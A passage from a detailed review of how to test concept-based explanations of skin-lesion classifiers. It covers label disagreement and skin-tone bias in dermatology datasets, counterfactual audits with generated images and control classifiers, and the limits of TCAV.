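| Blue-whitish veil | 0.35 | 80% | −0.11 | 0.76 |
| Irregular globules | 0.38 | 82% | −0.10 | 0.78 |
| Irregular blotches | 0.37 | 86% | 0.42 | 0.82 |
| Irregular vessels | 0.37 | 69% | 0.27 | 0.46 |

The negative kappas come largely from how the statistic treats very common features. Nearly every reader should see a veil in a picture chosen to illustrate one. If readers mark a veil 90% of the time, two of them will agree in 82% of cases by chance (0.9² + 0.1²). An observed agreement of 80% then gives a kappa of (0.80 − 0.82) / 0.18 = −0.11, the value in the table. Gwet's AC, another chance-corrected measure, is much less sensitive to how common a feature is. By that measure, agreement was still good or excellent for only 14 of the 31 features, even though experts had picked the images for their clarity.

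The readers agreed even less about where a feature was. They marked small patches of each image and disagreed on 81.5% of the patches that at least one reader had marked. This is a problem for any test that edits only a hand-drawn region.

When Liopyris and colleagues merged all the pigment-network features into one group, agreement that some network was present rose to 100%. The difficulty was deciding which type it was. This may partly explain why, when Rahman and colleagues checked predicted labels against PH2, the labels barely separated atypical networks from typical ones.

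Disagreement between labellers can't be detected if only one person labels the images. Kentley, Weber and colleagues (2023), in *Agreement Between Experts and an Untrained Crowd for Identifying Dermoscopic Features*, note that a single clinician supplied the feature labels for 2,595 images in the 2018 ISIC challenge. Rahman and colleagues used a detector from that challenge as a second check on their pigment-network edits, so the reliability of that check depends on one clinician's labels.

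Kentley and colleagues also suggest a cheaper source of second opinions. They asked app users, most of them not doctors, to identify six broad groups of features, and kept only the users who passed a test on known images. The users' median kappa against a panel of dermatologists was between 0.71 and 0.84. However, the users judged whether a network was present, not whether it was atypical, which experts struggle to judge.

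Daneshjou and colleagues report much higher agreement for SkinCon, where a second dermatologist reviewed 323 images and accepted 1,056 of 1,082 concept labels (97.6%). However, that reviewer saw the existing labels and marked the ones to accept, so the check could catch concepts wrongly recorded as present but not concepts the first dermatologist had missed.

In a separate check, two dermatologists independently labelled 956 images and agreed with the SkinCon labels 94% of the time, a figure that isn't corrected for chance. Judging by the first check, a typical image has three or four of the 48 concepts. If the 94% covers all 48, two people who each marked that many at random would agree on about 87% of them.

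### Duplicate images and conflicting records

Fitzpatrick 17k, the source of most SkinCon images, has other faults. Daneshjou and colleagues found photographs in it that did not show skin, and no biopsy confirmed its diagnoses. *When Annotation Patterns Are Learned* (Li, Bigliardi-Qi and colleagues, 2026) cites an independent audit that found many near-duplicate images and inconsistent skin-type labels. The audit's list keeps 11,394 of the original 16,577 images. Applying it to SkinCon reduced the number of Fitzpatrick 17k images there from 3,230 to 2,217.

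Wermelinger, Lionetti and colleagues (2026) used a different cleaning list in *Multi-Dataset Diagnostic Utility of Clinical Visual Concepts in AI Systems for Dermatology* and removed far fewer images, 244 of SkinCon's 3,886. Two studies of "cleaned" SkinCon data may therefore use quite different sets of images.

Duplicate images can hide label errors. If copies with the same wrong label are in both the training and test sets, a concept model can memorise that label and appear accurate when it repeats it. Duplicates can also expose errors, because if two copies of a photograph have different concept labels, at least one label is wrong. *Towards Reliable Dermatology Evaluation Benchmarks* (2023) reports that laypeople found near-duplicates about as well as experts in one large collection, but experts were better at finding label errors.

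Derm7pt contains a different kind of conflict, in which lesions with the same recorded concepts have different diagnoses. *Concept Inconsistency in Dermoscopic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Nápoles, Grau and Salgueiro, 2026) grouped the dataset's 1,011 images by their recorded values for all seven checklist structures, which gave 305 distinct profiles. Fifty of these profiles include both melanomas and other lesions. They cover 306 images, or 30.3% of the dataset, and 136 of the 252 melanomas. The count of conflicting profiles treats all other lesions as one class, so separating them by diagnosis could raise it but not lower it.

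No rule based only on the recorded concepts can classify all these images correctly. The best such rule correctly classifies the 705 images with consistent profiles, plus the larger diagnostic group in each mixed profile, which adds 226. The maximum accuracy is therefore 931 / 1,011 = 92.1%.

A concept bottleneck model can exceed this ceiling even if it passes on only yes-or-no or categorical concepts, because it uses its own predicted concepts rather than the recorded ones. If two images from different classes have the same recorded profile, the model can still classify both correctly by predicting different concepts for them. Nápoles and colleagues therefore go too far when they apply the ceiling to every model of this kind.

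A shared profile is not necessarily an error. Even with a blue-whitish veil, only 62% of Derm7pt lesions are melanomas. Two lesions can also differ in a feature not covered by the seven structures. About half of the 306 images show irregular dots and globules without a veil, a combination found in many harmless lesions. Adding more concepts does not remove the problem. Wermelinger and colleagues used 48 concepts, and a model fitted directly to the validation answers still reached an AUC of only 0.94.

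The diagnosis, rather than the concept label, may be in doubt. *Discordance, accuracy and reproducibility study of pathologists’ diagnosis of melanoma* reports that eight expert pathologists all agreed on 53.5% of 792 suspicious lesions. They all agreed on only 10 of the 73 melanomas that had not yet become invasive.

Some shared profiles look like mistakes. For example, a melanoma and a seborrhoeic keratosis both have hairpin-shaped vessels as their only recorded concept. Nápoles and colleagues describe the melanoma as having widespread irregular pigmentation and irregular vessels, which would make its profile wrong about both pigmentation and vessels. They say dermatologists still need to confirm this.

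To separate errors from real ambiguity, the team calculated the share of images in each mixed profile that belong to its smaller diagnostic group. They treat a share below 0.2 as a sign of annotation noise and a share near 0.5 as a sign of real ambiguity. This doesn't work for small profiles. A profile with one image of each diagnosis has a share of 0.5 even if it is mixed only because of an annotation error, and a share below 0.2 requires at least six images. Four of the five highly ambiguous profiles they list contain just two images.

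The method also can't detect an error that produces no conflict. For example, a profile with only one image is always consistent, even if its labels are wrong.

### When annotators miss a sign in one group of patients

Erythema, or redness, is harder to see on dark skin because pigment masks it and weakens the contrast between red and green. If annotators miss it there, the errors will all be false negatives in patients with dark skin. Li and colleagues tested SkinCon for this pattern.

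After removing duplicates, they had 1,176 images of light skin and 242 of dark skin. (They left 743 images of intermediate skin tones out of this comparison.) Comparing how often each group had the "erythema" label would have been misleading, because the two groups have different diseases. Instead, they fitted an equation for each concept that gave every disease its own starting point:

log odds of the label = constant for the disease + β · dark skin

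The variable "dark skin" is 1 for dark skin and 0 for light skin, and e^β is the odds ratio for dark versus light skin within the same disease. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference.

For erythema, the odds ratio was 0.17, with a 95% interval from 0.08 to 0.23. At that ratio, if 60% of the light-skin images of a disease had the erythema label, about 20% of the dark-skin images would have it. The ratio was 6.19 for hyperpigmentation (darkened patches) and 4.50 for hypopigmentation (lightened patches). The pattern persisted with the duplicates put back and with a second set of skin-type labels. Papules and scale, which don't depend on colour, showed no clear difference.

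These ratios don't prove that the labels are wrong. Li and colleagues think poor visibility is the most plausible explanation for the erythema ratio. The differences in pigmentation may be partly real, since inflammation leaves dark marks more often on darker skin.

They looked for confirmation in SkinCAP, a set of image captions checked by dermatologists. If SkinCon's annotator had missed redness on dark skin, then among images without the "erythema" label, captions should mention redness more often for dark skin than for light. The odds ratio should have been above 1, but it was 0.93, with an interval from 0.16 to 1.81, based on only 109 images of seven diseases. This did not confirm the suspected omissions, but the data were too sparse to rule them out. The dermatologists who checked the captions had also seen only the photographs, so they could have missed the same redness.

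The team then trained a concept model on the SkinCon labels. Its predictions for images it hadn't trained on showed the same pattern, with an odds ratio of 0.25 for erythema. When the team converted the model's probabilities into yes-or-no predictions, the ratio was 0.17, the same as in the labels. Nobody gave the model the patients' skin types, so it must have learned the difference from the images, possibly from skin colour itself.

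This is a problem for software that looks for label errors, which usually relies on a model trained on the same labels. The team tested three such detectors:

- Confident learning uses a model trained without the image in question and takes the probability it gives to the recorded label. A low probability suggests an error.
- The area under the margin (AUM) measures how strongly the model favours the recorded label, averaged over the course of training. A low value suggests an error.
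- Evidential uncertainty measures how little evidence the model has for its prediction, whether or not the prediction matches the label. A high value suggests an error.

If an image is labelled "no erythema" but the model gives erythema a probability of 0.8, the label gets a probability of only 0.2, and confident learning flags it as a possible error. But if the model has learned to predict erythema less often on dark skin, it may give erythema a probability of only 0.1 in an image where the labeller missed it. The wrong label then gets a probability of 0.9 and appears correct.

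The test used 643 images without an "erythema" label. The team treated the 188 whose captions mentioned redness as potential omissions. They compared the detectors with a baseline that ignored the image and used only how often SkinCon recorded erythema for the disease shown. The AUCs in the table measure how well each method ranked the potential omissions above the other images.

| Concept and group | Potential omissions / images | Disease-only baseline | Confident learning | AUM | Evidential uncertainty |
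|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erythema, all images | 188 / 643 | 0.723 | 0.633 | 0.646 | 0.483 |
| Erythema, dark skin | 37 / 121 | 0.618 | 0.474 | 0.517 | 0.455 |
| Erythema, light skin | 83 / 273 | 0.760 | 0.660 | 0.660 | 0.486 |
| Hyperpigmentation, all images | 42 / 1,604 | 0.749 | 0.672 | 0.751 | 0.664 |

For erythema, all three detectors did worse than the baseline, which doesn't examine the image, and evidential uncertainty did no better than chance. The comparison may favour the baseline. Whoever described a photograph may have mentioned redness because the suspected disease usually causes it, and the baseline relies on the same expectation. All the detectors also used the same concept model. Even so, a detector that examines the image should be able to beat this baseline.

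Acting on the warnings could have made the labels worse. Confident learning flagged "erythema present" labels about three to four times as often on dark skin as on light skin, but flagged "erythema absent" labels only about half as often. Following the warnings would have removed erythema labels mainly from dark skin and added them mainly to light skin.

Li and colleagues did not test counterfactual influence scores, so applying their findings to these scores is an inference. A CAV for erythema learned from SkinCon labels would draw on relatively few dark-skin images labelled with erythema. Its direction might therefore point partly towards lighter skin, and the erythema score would then include the classifier's response to skin tone. An image generator trained on the labels might lighten the skin whenever it added redness. In either case the score could look normal, so nobody would have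 a reason to check the labels.

Li and colleagues compared label rates within each disease, which requires neither a classifier nor an influence score. They recommend doing this for every concept and comparing any error detector with a disease-only baseline. They also want annotation guidelines to explain that redness on dark skin often looks violet or dusky.

### Which scores should prompt a second look at the labels?

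To validate influence scores as error detectors, researchers would have to add known errors to reliable concept labels and check whether the scores identified the affected concepts. Some of these errors should be systematic, since a model can learn those. Rahman and colleagues instead tested whether their scores could recover the concept that a classifier had learned to detect. Without a validation study, the patterns below rest on reasoning about how the scores work.

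| Pattern | Possible label error | Other explanations | Check that helps separate them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unexpected sign, such as a known warning sign that lowers the melanoma score | The labels track a different feature | The concept accompanies a shortcut; the sign really is more common in this dataset's harmless lesions; the edit changed something else | Dermatologists re-read a sample of originals and edited images without seeing the labels or scores |
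| Influence close to zero | Random errors have blurred the concept | The classifier ignores the concept; another concept makes up for it; the edits failed; positive and negative effects cancel out | Measure how often the edits work, inspect scores for single images, and edit related concepts together |
| Two label sets give different scores | One or both sets contain errors | The annotators used different definitions; the sets cover different patients | Several experts label the disputed images using one written definition |
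| Scores differ between patient groups | Annotators miss the sign more often in one group | The sign looks different or means something different there; the classifier uses a shortcut linked to the group; edits work less well in one group | Compare label rates within each disease and edit success in each group, then have experts re-examine the patients or better photographs |

Agreement between two sets of concept labels is weaker evidence that they are correct when the models that produced them learned from the same images. Rahman and colleagues labelled one set of images with two concept models that had both learned from the same Derm7pt images. They used one model's labels to build pairs of images that differed mainly in a single concept. According to the other model's labels, some of those pairs also differed in other concepts by up to 0.90 standard deviations, so the two sets of labels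 clearly disagreed. Where they agree, however, the models may share a mistake. TCAV can also appear to pass a test because of a shared mistake, if its concept examples and the classifier under test rely on the same faulty labels.

A score close to zero is especially hard to interpret when concepts overlap. Wermelinger and colleagues studied this with SkinLex, a set of 20,411 records that combines four collections and uses SkinCon's 48 concepts. They trained models to predict nine broad disease categories from the concept labels alone. They then removed one concept at a time and retrained, but performance changed little, even without brown pigmentation, the concept with the largest effect.

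They then removed concepts one at a time. The model could lose 18 of the 48 without a significant fall in AUC, but only 8 without a fall in average precision, which gives more weight to finding the rarer diseases. They warn that this doesn't identify 18 useless concepts, because the remaining concepts can compensate for a missing one, and chance may determine which of two similar concepts is removed first. The concepts were not all interchangeable, since the AUC was 0.829 with the full set but 0.711 with shapes alone and 0.690 with colours alone.

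For two of SkinLex's sources, a language model extracted the concepts from captions, so a feature that a caption doesn't mention can be recorded as absent. Some concepts may therefore have seemed dispensable partly because their labels were poor.

Overlapping concepts can hide an effect in a counterfactual test, even though the test doesn't retrain the classifier. Suppose a classifier adds 2 to the logit if a lesion has a veil, irregular streaks or both. On a lesion with both, removing the two together lowers the logit by 2, but removing either one alone doesn't change it. Both concepts therefore score 0 on that lesion, even if every label is correct.

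## Do the scores recover a known answer?

Testers can't tell whether an influence score for an ordinary melanoma classifier is right, because nobody knows in advance which concepts the classifier uses. They can check the test on a positive control, a classifier trained to detect one concept. A valid test should rank that concept first. They can also run the test on a null classifier, trained on shuffled diagnoses, where any influence scores arise without the classifier having learned the real diagnosis.

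### Tests with planted signals

The early known-answer tests used artificial signals. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) used hand and knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. In one experiment, they pasted a hospital's tag onto the hand X-rays of every child who had not reached puberty, then trained a network to sort the X-rays by bone age. They trained other networks on images with a striped pattern or a blurred background.

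To confirm that a network relied on a signal, the team added the signal to images the network had placed in other classes. They counted the network as relying on the signal if more than 85% of the predictions switched to the class linked with it, and as normal if fewer than 10% switched for every signal. This was also a counterfactual test, and it is easy to trust because a program can paste a tag exactly.

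They then tried several explanation methods on these networks. When they knew which signal to look for, TCAV and maps of influential pixels detected the tag and the stripes, but were less effective for the blur. When the signal was unknown, no method reliably distinguished the faulty networks from the normal ones. The pixel maps also gave false alarms on normal networks.

In one study, 200 people rated whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier. None of the explanations helped people who had not been warned about spurious signals. Among those who had been warned, only TCAV seemed to help, and only for visible signals.

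A hospital tag is much easier to find than a pigment network, because clinical structures have fuzzy edges and often occur together. A method that finds a planted tag, or the microscope lens that Rane and colleagues used, may still confuse two dermoscopic signs. Rahman and colleagues therefore built controls for the clinical signs, which they believe nobody had done before for dermatology classifiers.

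### A generator with seven settings

Their generator is a diffusion model that produces 128 × 128 pixel images of skin lesions. They trained it on all 584 melanomas in ISIC 2020, each used five times, and 8,760 benign images. The pseudo-labels came from a concept bottleneck model, called the labelling model here, which had given each image a value between 0 and 1 for every checklist structure.

The generator builds each image from random noise rather than editing a patient's photograph. To score a concept, the team raises its setting from 0 to 1, keeping the noise the same, and averages the change in the classifier's logit.

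The other six settings stayed fixed at values from one of four starting points. Two starting points used the concept values of real images, one from 64 benign lesions and the other from 62 melanomas. The other two were prototypes, one with typically low values for every concept and one with very high values. Images from the melanoma prototype looked less like real melanomas, so the team used the prototypes only to decide whether controls passed and based the main results on the starting points from real images.

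The first images had unnatural colours. Between 78.5% and 84.8% fell outside the colour range that contains 99% of real images. The cause was the starting noise, since a slight excess of one colour in the noise carried through to the finished image. The average noise in the red, green and blue channels predicted about 90% of the variation in the images' average colour. The team fitted the relationship as a linear equation:

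average colour = W · average noise + b

For each image, they then drew a target colour from the range found in real lesions, calculated the average noise that would produce it, and shifted the noise to match. With the same noise patterns, the share of colour outliers fell to between 6.6% and 13.3%. Getting the colours right matters because changing only the target colour moved the melanoma classifiers' logits by 0.84 to 2.49 on average.

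The team measured what each setting changed with their second concept model, which they had compared with the PH2 experts. This report calls it the checking model. They called a setting target-dominant if it raised its own concept more than any other setting raised that concept. The settings for pigment network, vascular structures, pigmentation and regression structures passed this test from all four starting points. The settings for the veil, streaks, and dots and globules did not, so the audit gives little reliable information about those concepts.

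Target dominance is a weak requirement, because a setting can meet it and still change other concepts. Raising the pigmentation setting increased measured pigmentation and streaks by 3.2 standard deviations (SD) each, and the veil by 7.2 SD. The setting still met the requirement because no other setting raised pigmentation as much. The regression setting also raised the veil, by 2.2 SD, and the vascular setting lowered the pigment network by 1.1 SD.

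The 7.2 SD increase may overstate how much the images changed. Veils are rare in ISIC 2020, so the measured veil probably varies little between real images, and a modest increase can amount to many standard deviations. Even so, a pigmentation score from this generator measures the classifier's response to several changes at once.

### Why the first controls failed

The team wrote a pass rule into their code before the first run. For each positive control, the control's own concept had to have the largest positive and significant effect from at least three of the four starting points. The null classifier's largest effect had to be less than a quarter of the typical largest effect in the melanoma classifiers.

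They made two positive controls, one for pigmentation and one for the veil. For each, they sorted the training images by that concept's label and trained a classifier to tell the top quarter from the bottom quarter. The pigmentation control passed, but the veil control failed from all four starting points, which made the audit invalid by its own rule.

The control was badly flawed. Only 41 of the 33,126 images had a veil value of 0.5 or more, so nearly all the images in the top quarter also lacked a clear veil. The two groups differed by only 0.33 SD in the veil, but by 1.22 SD in vascular structures and by 1.12 SD in the opposite direction in pigment network. A classifier trained to separate these groups could therefore do so more easily using vascular structures than using the veil.

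The audit's scores fitted this explanation. The vascular and pigmentation settings each raised the control's logit by 4.9, while the veil setting raised it by 1.2. But the veil setting was not target-dominant, so it might have scored low even on a good control.

To repair the controls, the team paired images one to one. For each image with a high value for the target concept, they looked for one with a low value, the same melanoma label and similar values for the other six concepts. They discarded pairs that differed too much. A classifier trained on the remaining images has to separate them by the target concept or by something the labels don't record.

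The team built matched controls for the four target-dominant concepts. The paired groups differed by 2.14 to 4.17 SD in the target concept and by at most 0.158 SD in any other concept. Each concept had four controls, three using a ResNet-50 (a common image network) and one using a different kind, a vision transformer.

All 16 controls passed. Thirteen passed from all four starting points, and the other three, all for regression, passed from three. From the realistic starting points, raising the target setting increased the control's logit by 3.1 to 8.8.

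The team chose this design after seeing the first one fail. They fixed its rules in the code before running the matched controls but did not register them externally. This is a weaker safeguard than a plan fixed at the outset, but they repaired a visibly unbalanced control and kept the same pass mark for each positive control.

Another weakness was that the labelling model had supplied the labels for both the generator and the controls. If it labelled dark colour as an atypical network, the same error would affect both and the control would still pass. The team therefore built a new set of matched controls with labels from the checking model. They found enough pairs for pigment network (154), vascular structures (190) and pigmentation (109), but only 37 for regression, below their minimum of 50.

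All 12 new controls passed from every starting point. The four controls for each concept learned from the same pairs, so these results are closer to three independent confirmations than to 12.

Both concept models were trained on Derm7pt, so they could still make the same mistake. This is most plausible for the pigment network, which the checking model classified poorly in PH2. The controls give good evidence that the audit can identify the visual pattern a classifier learned from a label. They don't show that the pattern matches the label's name, so a mislabelled concept could still go undetected.

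### TCAV on the same controls

The team also ran TCAV, with a comparable pass mark. The target concept had to have the highest average score, significantly different from those of random directions, in at least six of eight combinations of layer, concept examples and test images. TCAV recovered 11 of the 16 matched controls that used the labelling model's labels. It failed on all four vision transformers and on one pigmentation control. TCAV also passed the flawed veil control, because the concept examples it used came from the same unbalanced labels as the control.

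The table compares the counterfactual test with the TCAV implementation in the Captum software library and with an observational attribution method. The observational method used 969 real images to regress each classifier's logit on the checking model's concept values and each image's average colour. The last column gives the average rank correlation between the concept scores of two classifiers from separate training runs of the same architecture.

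| Method | Controls recovered, labelling model's labels | Controls recovered, checking model's labels | Agreement between training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual audit | 16 of 16 | 12 of 12 | 0.88 |
| TCAV, the team's version | 11 of 16 | Not tested | 0.32 |
| TCAV, Captum | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 0.21 |
| Observational attribution | 16 of 16 | 12 of 12 | 0.98 |

The regression did as well as the audit, but pairing the images made the test easy for regression. Regression goes wrong mainly when concepts occur together, and the pairing removed most of that overlap from the controls. The regression's score of 12 out of 12 is also circular, because the checking model supplied both the controls' labels and the values used in the regression.

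The comparison may somewhat understate how well TCAV works. The team balanced the images used to train the controls, but took TCAV's concept examples from the 10% of images with the highest labels, without balancing the other concepts. Each CAV may therefore have pointed partly towards several concepts.

TCAV also has a technical problem in the last layers of some networks. In ResNet-50 and EfficientNet-B0, another common network, only averaging and a linear step follow the last layer. If a is the averaged activations and w the weights of the linear step, then:

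logit = w · a + b

The slope along a CAV v is w · v, which doesn't depend on the image, so every image has the same slope. The TCAV score is the share of images with a positive slope, so it must be exactly 0 or 1.

If the weights are (2, −1), a CAV of (0.6, 0.8) gives a slope of 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4 for every image, so the TCAV score is 1. A CAV of (0.28, 0.96), only about 21 degrees away, gives a slope of 0.56 − 0.96 = −0.4 and a score of 0. A small change in the concept examples can therefore move the score from 1 to 0. The team ran Captum only on the last of their chosen layers, where 95.8% of the scores were exactly 0 or 1.

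This saturation can't explain most of the failures of the team's own TCAV, because four of the five were on vision transformers. The results also cover only the layers and versions the team tried.

### What classifiers trained on shuffled labels revealed

The first null classifier gave almost the same output for every image. Its logits on real images had an SD of 0.12, against 2.1 to 3.4 for the melanoma classifiers, so any change in its logit was bound to be small. This made the audit look much better than TCAV. The null classifier's largest effect was 2.3% of the melanoma classifiers' typical largest effect in the audit, compared with 83% in TCAV. When the team divided each classifier's effects by the SD of its logits, the audit's figure rose to 47%, well above the 25% limit.

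They then trained 17 more null classifiers, each with a different shuffle of the melanoma labels. Across all 18, 13% of the audit's tests came out positive and significant. These networks have learned nothing useful about melanoma, but they still respond to colours and textures in arbitrary ways. The significance test measures whether one fixed network responds consistently across many generated images. An arbitrary response can be very consistent, and generating more images would only increase its significance.

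Ranking the concepts didn't solve the problem. Eleven of the 18 null classifiers responded most strongly to the pigmentation setting. Five would have passed as positive controls, four for pigmentation and one for pigment network.

The team found a better measure, the standardised margin:

margin = (target's effect − largest effect of any other concept) / SD of the classifier's logits on real images

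Suppose the target concept raises a control classifier's logit by 4.0, the next concept raises it by 1.5, and the logits have an SD of 2.5. The control's margin is then (4.0 − 1.5) / 2.5 = 1.0. A null classifier with effects of 0.10 and 0.08 and an SD of 0.12 also ranks the target first, but its margin is only 0.17.

All 16 matched controls for pigment network and vascular structures had larger margins than any null classifier, as did seven of the eight pigmentation controls. The regression controls had margins between −0.06 and +0.04, so their earlier passes were very narrow. The team devised this measure after seeing the results, and it still needs testing on new controls.

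### What the melanoma classifiers responded to

The team audited 15 melanoma classifiers trained on ISIC 2020, covering three architectures with five training runs each. Raising the pigmentation setting increased the melanoma logit in all 15, by 3.12 on average, which multiplies the predicted odds of melanoma by about 23. It also increased the logit in all six classifiers trained on HAM10000, by 4.01 on average.

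The comparison with the null classifiers used the first six ISIC 2020 classifiers. The standardised effect in the table is the change in the logit divided by the standard deviation of the classifier's logits on real images.

| Setting | Average change in logit, six ISIC 2020 classifiers | Standardised effect | 95th percentile of null classifiers | Average change in logit, six HAM10000 classifiers |
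|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pigmentation | +2.77 | 1.01 | 0.88 | +4.01 |
| Regression structures | +2.17 | 0.78 | 0.43 | +0.53 |
| Vascular structures | +0.29 | 0.11 | 0.05 | −1.08 |

The pigmentation effect was about four times the average for the null classifiers but not far above their 95th percentile, which is imprecise because there were only 18 null classifiers. It is more reassuring that no group of six null classifiers with the same mix of architectures reached an average of 1.01, and that the effect appeared in every retrained classifier.

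The effect of regression did not transfer to HAM10000, where only one of the six classifiers showed a clear increase. Both datasets went through the same generator, so their agreement on pigmentation is not fully independent confirmation.

The pigmentation setting also changed the veil, the streaks and the colour, so the team used a regression to estimate how much each change contributed to the change in the logit. The regression included the measured changes in all seven concepts and in average colour. In the six ISIC 2020 classifiers, the veil contributed only 0.09 to 0.50 logits, while pigmentation contributed 0.38 to 1.38 and colour 0.38 to 1.40. The average logit still rose by about 2 in the image series where pigmentation rose more than any other measured concept, though there were only 31 of these series.

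The veil therefore probably doesn't explain most of the pigmentation score, but colour may explain as much of it as pigmentation does. As in the CDCT results, average colour can't separate a real sign from a shortcut. The measured changes also explained only 10% to 29% of the variance in the logits, so something the checking model doesn't measure could matter more. The team added this analysis after the main audit.

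Cross-talk seems to have hidden an effect in the vascular results. On real images, the regression ranked vascular structures first for all six ISIC 2020 classifiers, yet the vascular setting raised their logits by only 0.29 on average. The breakdown shows that the vascular change itself added 0.40 to 1.25 to the logit, but the setting also reduced other concepts, which lowered the logit by 0.12 to 0.77. The total alone would wrongly suggest that vessels have little influence on these classifiers.

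For regression structures, the two methods gave opposite signs for the relationship with the melanoma logit. Raising the setting increased the logit, but on real images a higher measured value went with a lower logit after adjusting for the other concepts. The breakdown recovered only two of the four regression controls, so it couldn't show which sign was right.

The pigment-network setting had almost no effect on the ISIC 2020 classifiers, +0.05 on average. This is surprising because an atypical network is a major sign on the checklist and irregular pigmentation only a minor one. There are several possible reasons besides the classifiers ignoring it:

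- The generator and the classifiers worked with 128-pixel images, which may lose the network's fine lines.
- The labels count no network as 0, a typical network as 0.5 and an atypical one as 1. The setting therefore adds a network as well as making it atypical, and the two changes could have opposite effects.
- No dermatologist examined the generated images, so nobody has confirmed that a high setting produces an atypical network.

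The generated images also lack much of what the classifiers use in real ones. The classifiers separated generated melanomas from generated benign lesions with AUCs of 0.629 to 0.677, while the ISIC 2020 classifiers scored 0.870 to 0.913 on real images. The classifiers may therefore respond differently to the settings than to the same changes in patients.

### Invented images with a known rule

A matched control has a known training target, but it may detect that target through accompanying features. With invented images, researchers can set the whole rule that links concepts to classes. *Measuring What Matters* describes such a benchmark for concept bottleneck models. Its main test uses drawings of fictional robots called Glorps and Drents. A formula calculates each robot's chance of being a Glorp from its body parts. Pointed feet and antennae raise that chance, and knees lower it.

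The study compared a correct list of concepts with an incomplete one that an annotator might compile from a partial sample. The training images included only six of the ten foot shapes, so the incomplete list omitted the other four. In a third version, CLIP, an image-and-text model, labelled the concepts on the incomplete list, and the team used a bottleneck model designed for automatic labels. An ordinary network without concepts reached 88% accuracy.

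| Concepts and labels | Accuracy with predicted concepts | Accuracy after correcting every concept |
|---|---|---|
| Correct list, true labels | 84.5% | 92.0% |
| Incomplete list, true labels | 77.6% | 85.7% |
| Incomplete list, labels from CLIP | 71.9% | 53.6% |

With the incomplete list, even perfect corrections left the bottleneck model less accurate than the ordinary network. Most errors were on robots whose foot shapes were missing from the list. Three more flexible bottleneck designs, which can pass on information beyond the listed concepts, did not beat the ordinary network either. A medical checklist that omits a sign could cause the same problem.

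With CLIP's labels, supplying the true concepts reduced accuracy by 18 points. To find out why, the team rounded the model's own concept predictions to 0 or 1. This changed none of its yes-or-no answers, but accuracy fell by a similar amount. The model had relied on leakage, the extra information in its fractional values. If a tester overwrites a fractional value, the influence score will mix the effect of the concept with the effect of losing that information. Rounding the predictions first is an easy way to check for leakage. The study reports the same loss of accuracy on two real datasets.

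Average label accuracy can also hide an important fault. When the team compared corrections from a simulated expert and a language model, both were right about 80% of the time, but the expert's corrections achieved 42% of the possible gain and the language model's only 11%. The language model's errors were concentrated on knees, the concept that most often needed correcting.

In another experiment, the team forced the weight for knees to be zero or positive, as a developer might do with a finding that seems harmless. The true weight was negative, so training set it to zero. This raised accuracy before any corrections, because the model could not detect knees reliably in the small drawings and its guesses had been causing errors. An influence score would correctly show that the model does not use knees, although knees help determine the class. Correcting all the concepts improved the constrained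 model by only one or two points, compared with about eight for the unconstrained model.

The benchmark's second task, checking completed Sudoku boards, shows how small errors add up when a decision depends on many concepts. A valid board must satisfy 27 rules. If a model misjudges each rule independently 1% of the time, it will make at least one error on about 24% of boards. With a 3% error rate, it will do so on about 56%.

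These experiments test how bottleneck models use and lose concept information. They don't compare influence scores with the known rule, though the benchmark would allow it. Its developers expect a finding to transfer only to real tasks with the same mechanism, and they warn that the accuracies may be too optimistic.

### Do concept outputs follow the image?

In *ConceptSMILE*, Mollapour, Dehghani and colleagues (2026) examine an earlier step, whether a concept score depends on the part of the image that shows the concept. They used 40 retinal photographs, ten from each of four public datasets, and three concepts: lesions, blood vessels and the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. The scores came either from MedSAM, a model that outlines structures in medical images, or from a vision-language model that answered a fixed question about each image.

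The program divides each photograph into about seven regions, blacks out different combinations of them, and records how the concept scores change. It then fits a simpler model that predicts these changes from which regions are blacked out. The team assessed the results in five ways, including how well the simpler model fitted, whether important regions matched clinical evidence, and whether adding a date or a logo changed the explanations.

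No source of concept scores was best on every test. The simpler model explained about 85% of the variance in MedSAM's responses and 51% in the vision-language model's. But blacking out more of the relevant area reliably changed the vision-language model's vessel score in all four datasets (correlations of 0.58 to 0.71), while MedSAM's vessel correlations were weaker and not significant. Adding a date hardly affected MedSAM's explanations for the optic disc, but adding a logo considerably changed its explanations for vessels (overlap of 0.25 to 0.43, where 1 means no change).

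An explanation could fit well and still point to the wrong place. In one dataset, the simpler model explained 89% of the variance in MedSAM's lesion scores, but the AUC for ranking lesion regions above others was 0.18, far below chance. Some of the published results for the vision-language model need checking, because its region-accuracy figures for one dataset match its model-fit figures for another to four decimal places.

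Mollapour and colleagues did not audit a diagnostic classifier, so their results don't show whether any diagnosis depends on these concepts. They also acknowledge that the method doesn't prove causation and that no clinicians validated it. Seven regions are very coarse for small lesions, and blacking out a patch can itself change a model's response for reasons unrelated to the hidden structure.

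## How is a suspected fault confirmed and corrected?

When a score looks suspicious, the tester has to find out whether the fault lies in the labels, the classifier or neither, because the remedies differ. A reasonable sequence is to relabel a sample of images, retrain anything trained on the old labels, repeat the test, and then try the classifier on data where the suspected correlation no longer holds.

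### Relabelling and repeating the test

Experts re-read a mixture of flagged and unflagged images without knowing which are which. The unflagged images provide a baseline for how often these experts change labels. Suppose they change 30 of 100 flagged labels. If they also change 28 of 100 unflagged labels, the concept is hard to label in both groups, and flagging barely helped find errors. If they change only 5 of the unflagged labels, the errors are concentrated in the images flagged by the score.

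Readers relabelling the images shouldn't see the old labels, the diagnosis or the classifier's output. In *When Lower Harm Misleads*, Lai, Yue and colleagues (2026) used a suitable procedure to label breast ultrasound images. A breast radiologist and a breast sonographer independently recorded six features, such as the lesion's shape and margin, using the same rules. A senior reader with 16 years' experience settled every disagreement. None of the three knew the pathology or the model's predictions. The readers could also mark a feature as not assessable. This option would help with redness on dark skin, where "absent" may only mean "not visible in this photograph".

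Developers have to retrain a concept bottleneck model after correcting its concept labels, because it learned from them. An ordinary classifier learned only from diagnoses, so correcting concept labels doesn't change it. The tester instead retrains the testing tool, such as the CAV or the image generator. Since the classifier is the same, a large change in the score means the old score depended on faulty labels.

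Retraining will change the score somewhat even if the labels stay the same, because training involves chance. The tester can measure this change by also retraining on the old labels with a new random seed. If the veil's score falls from 1.5 to 0.5 with corrected labels but only to 1.4 with the old ones, correcting the labels probably caused most of the drop.

| Step | Mislabelled concept | Shortcut | Real sign |
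|---|---|---|---|
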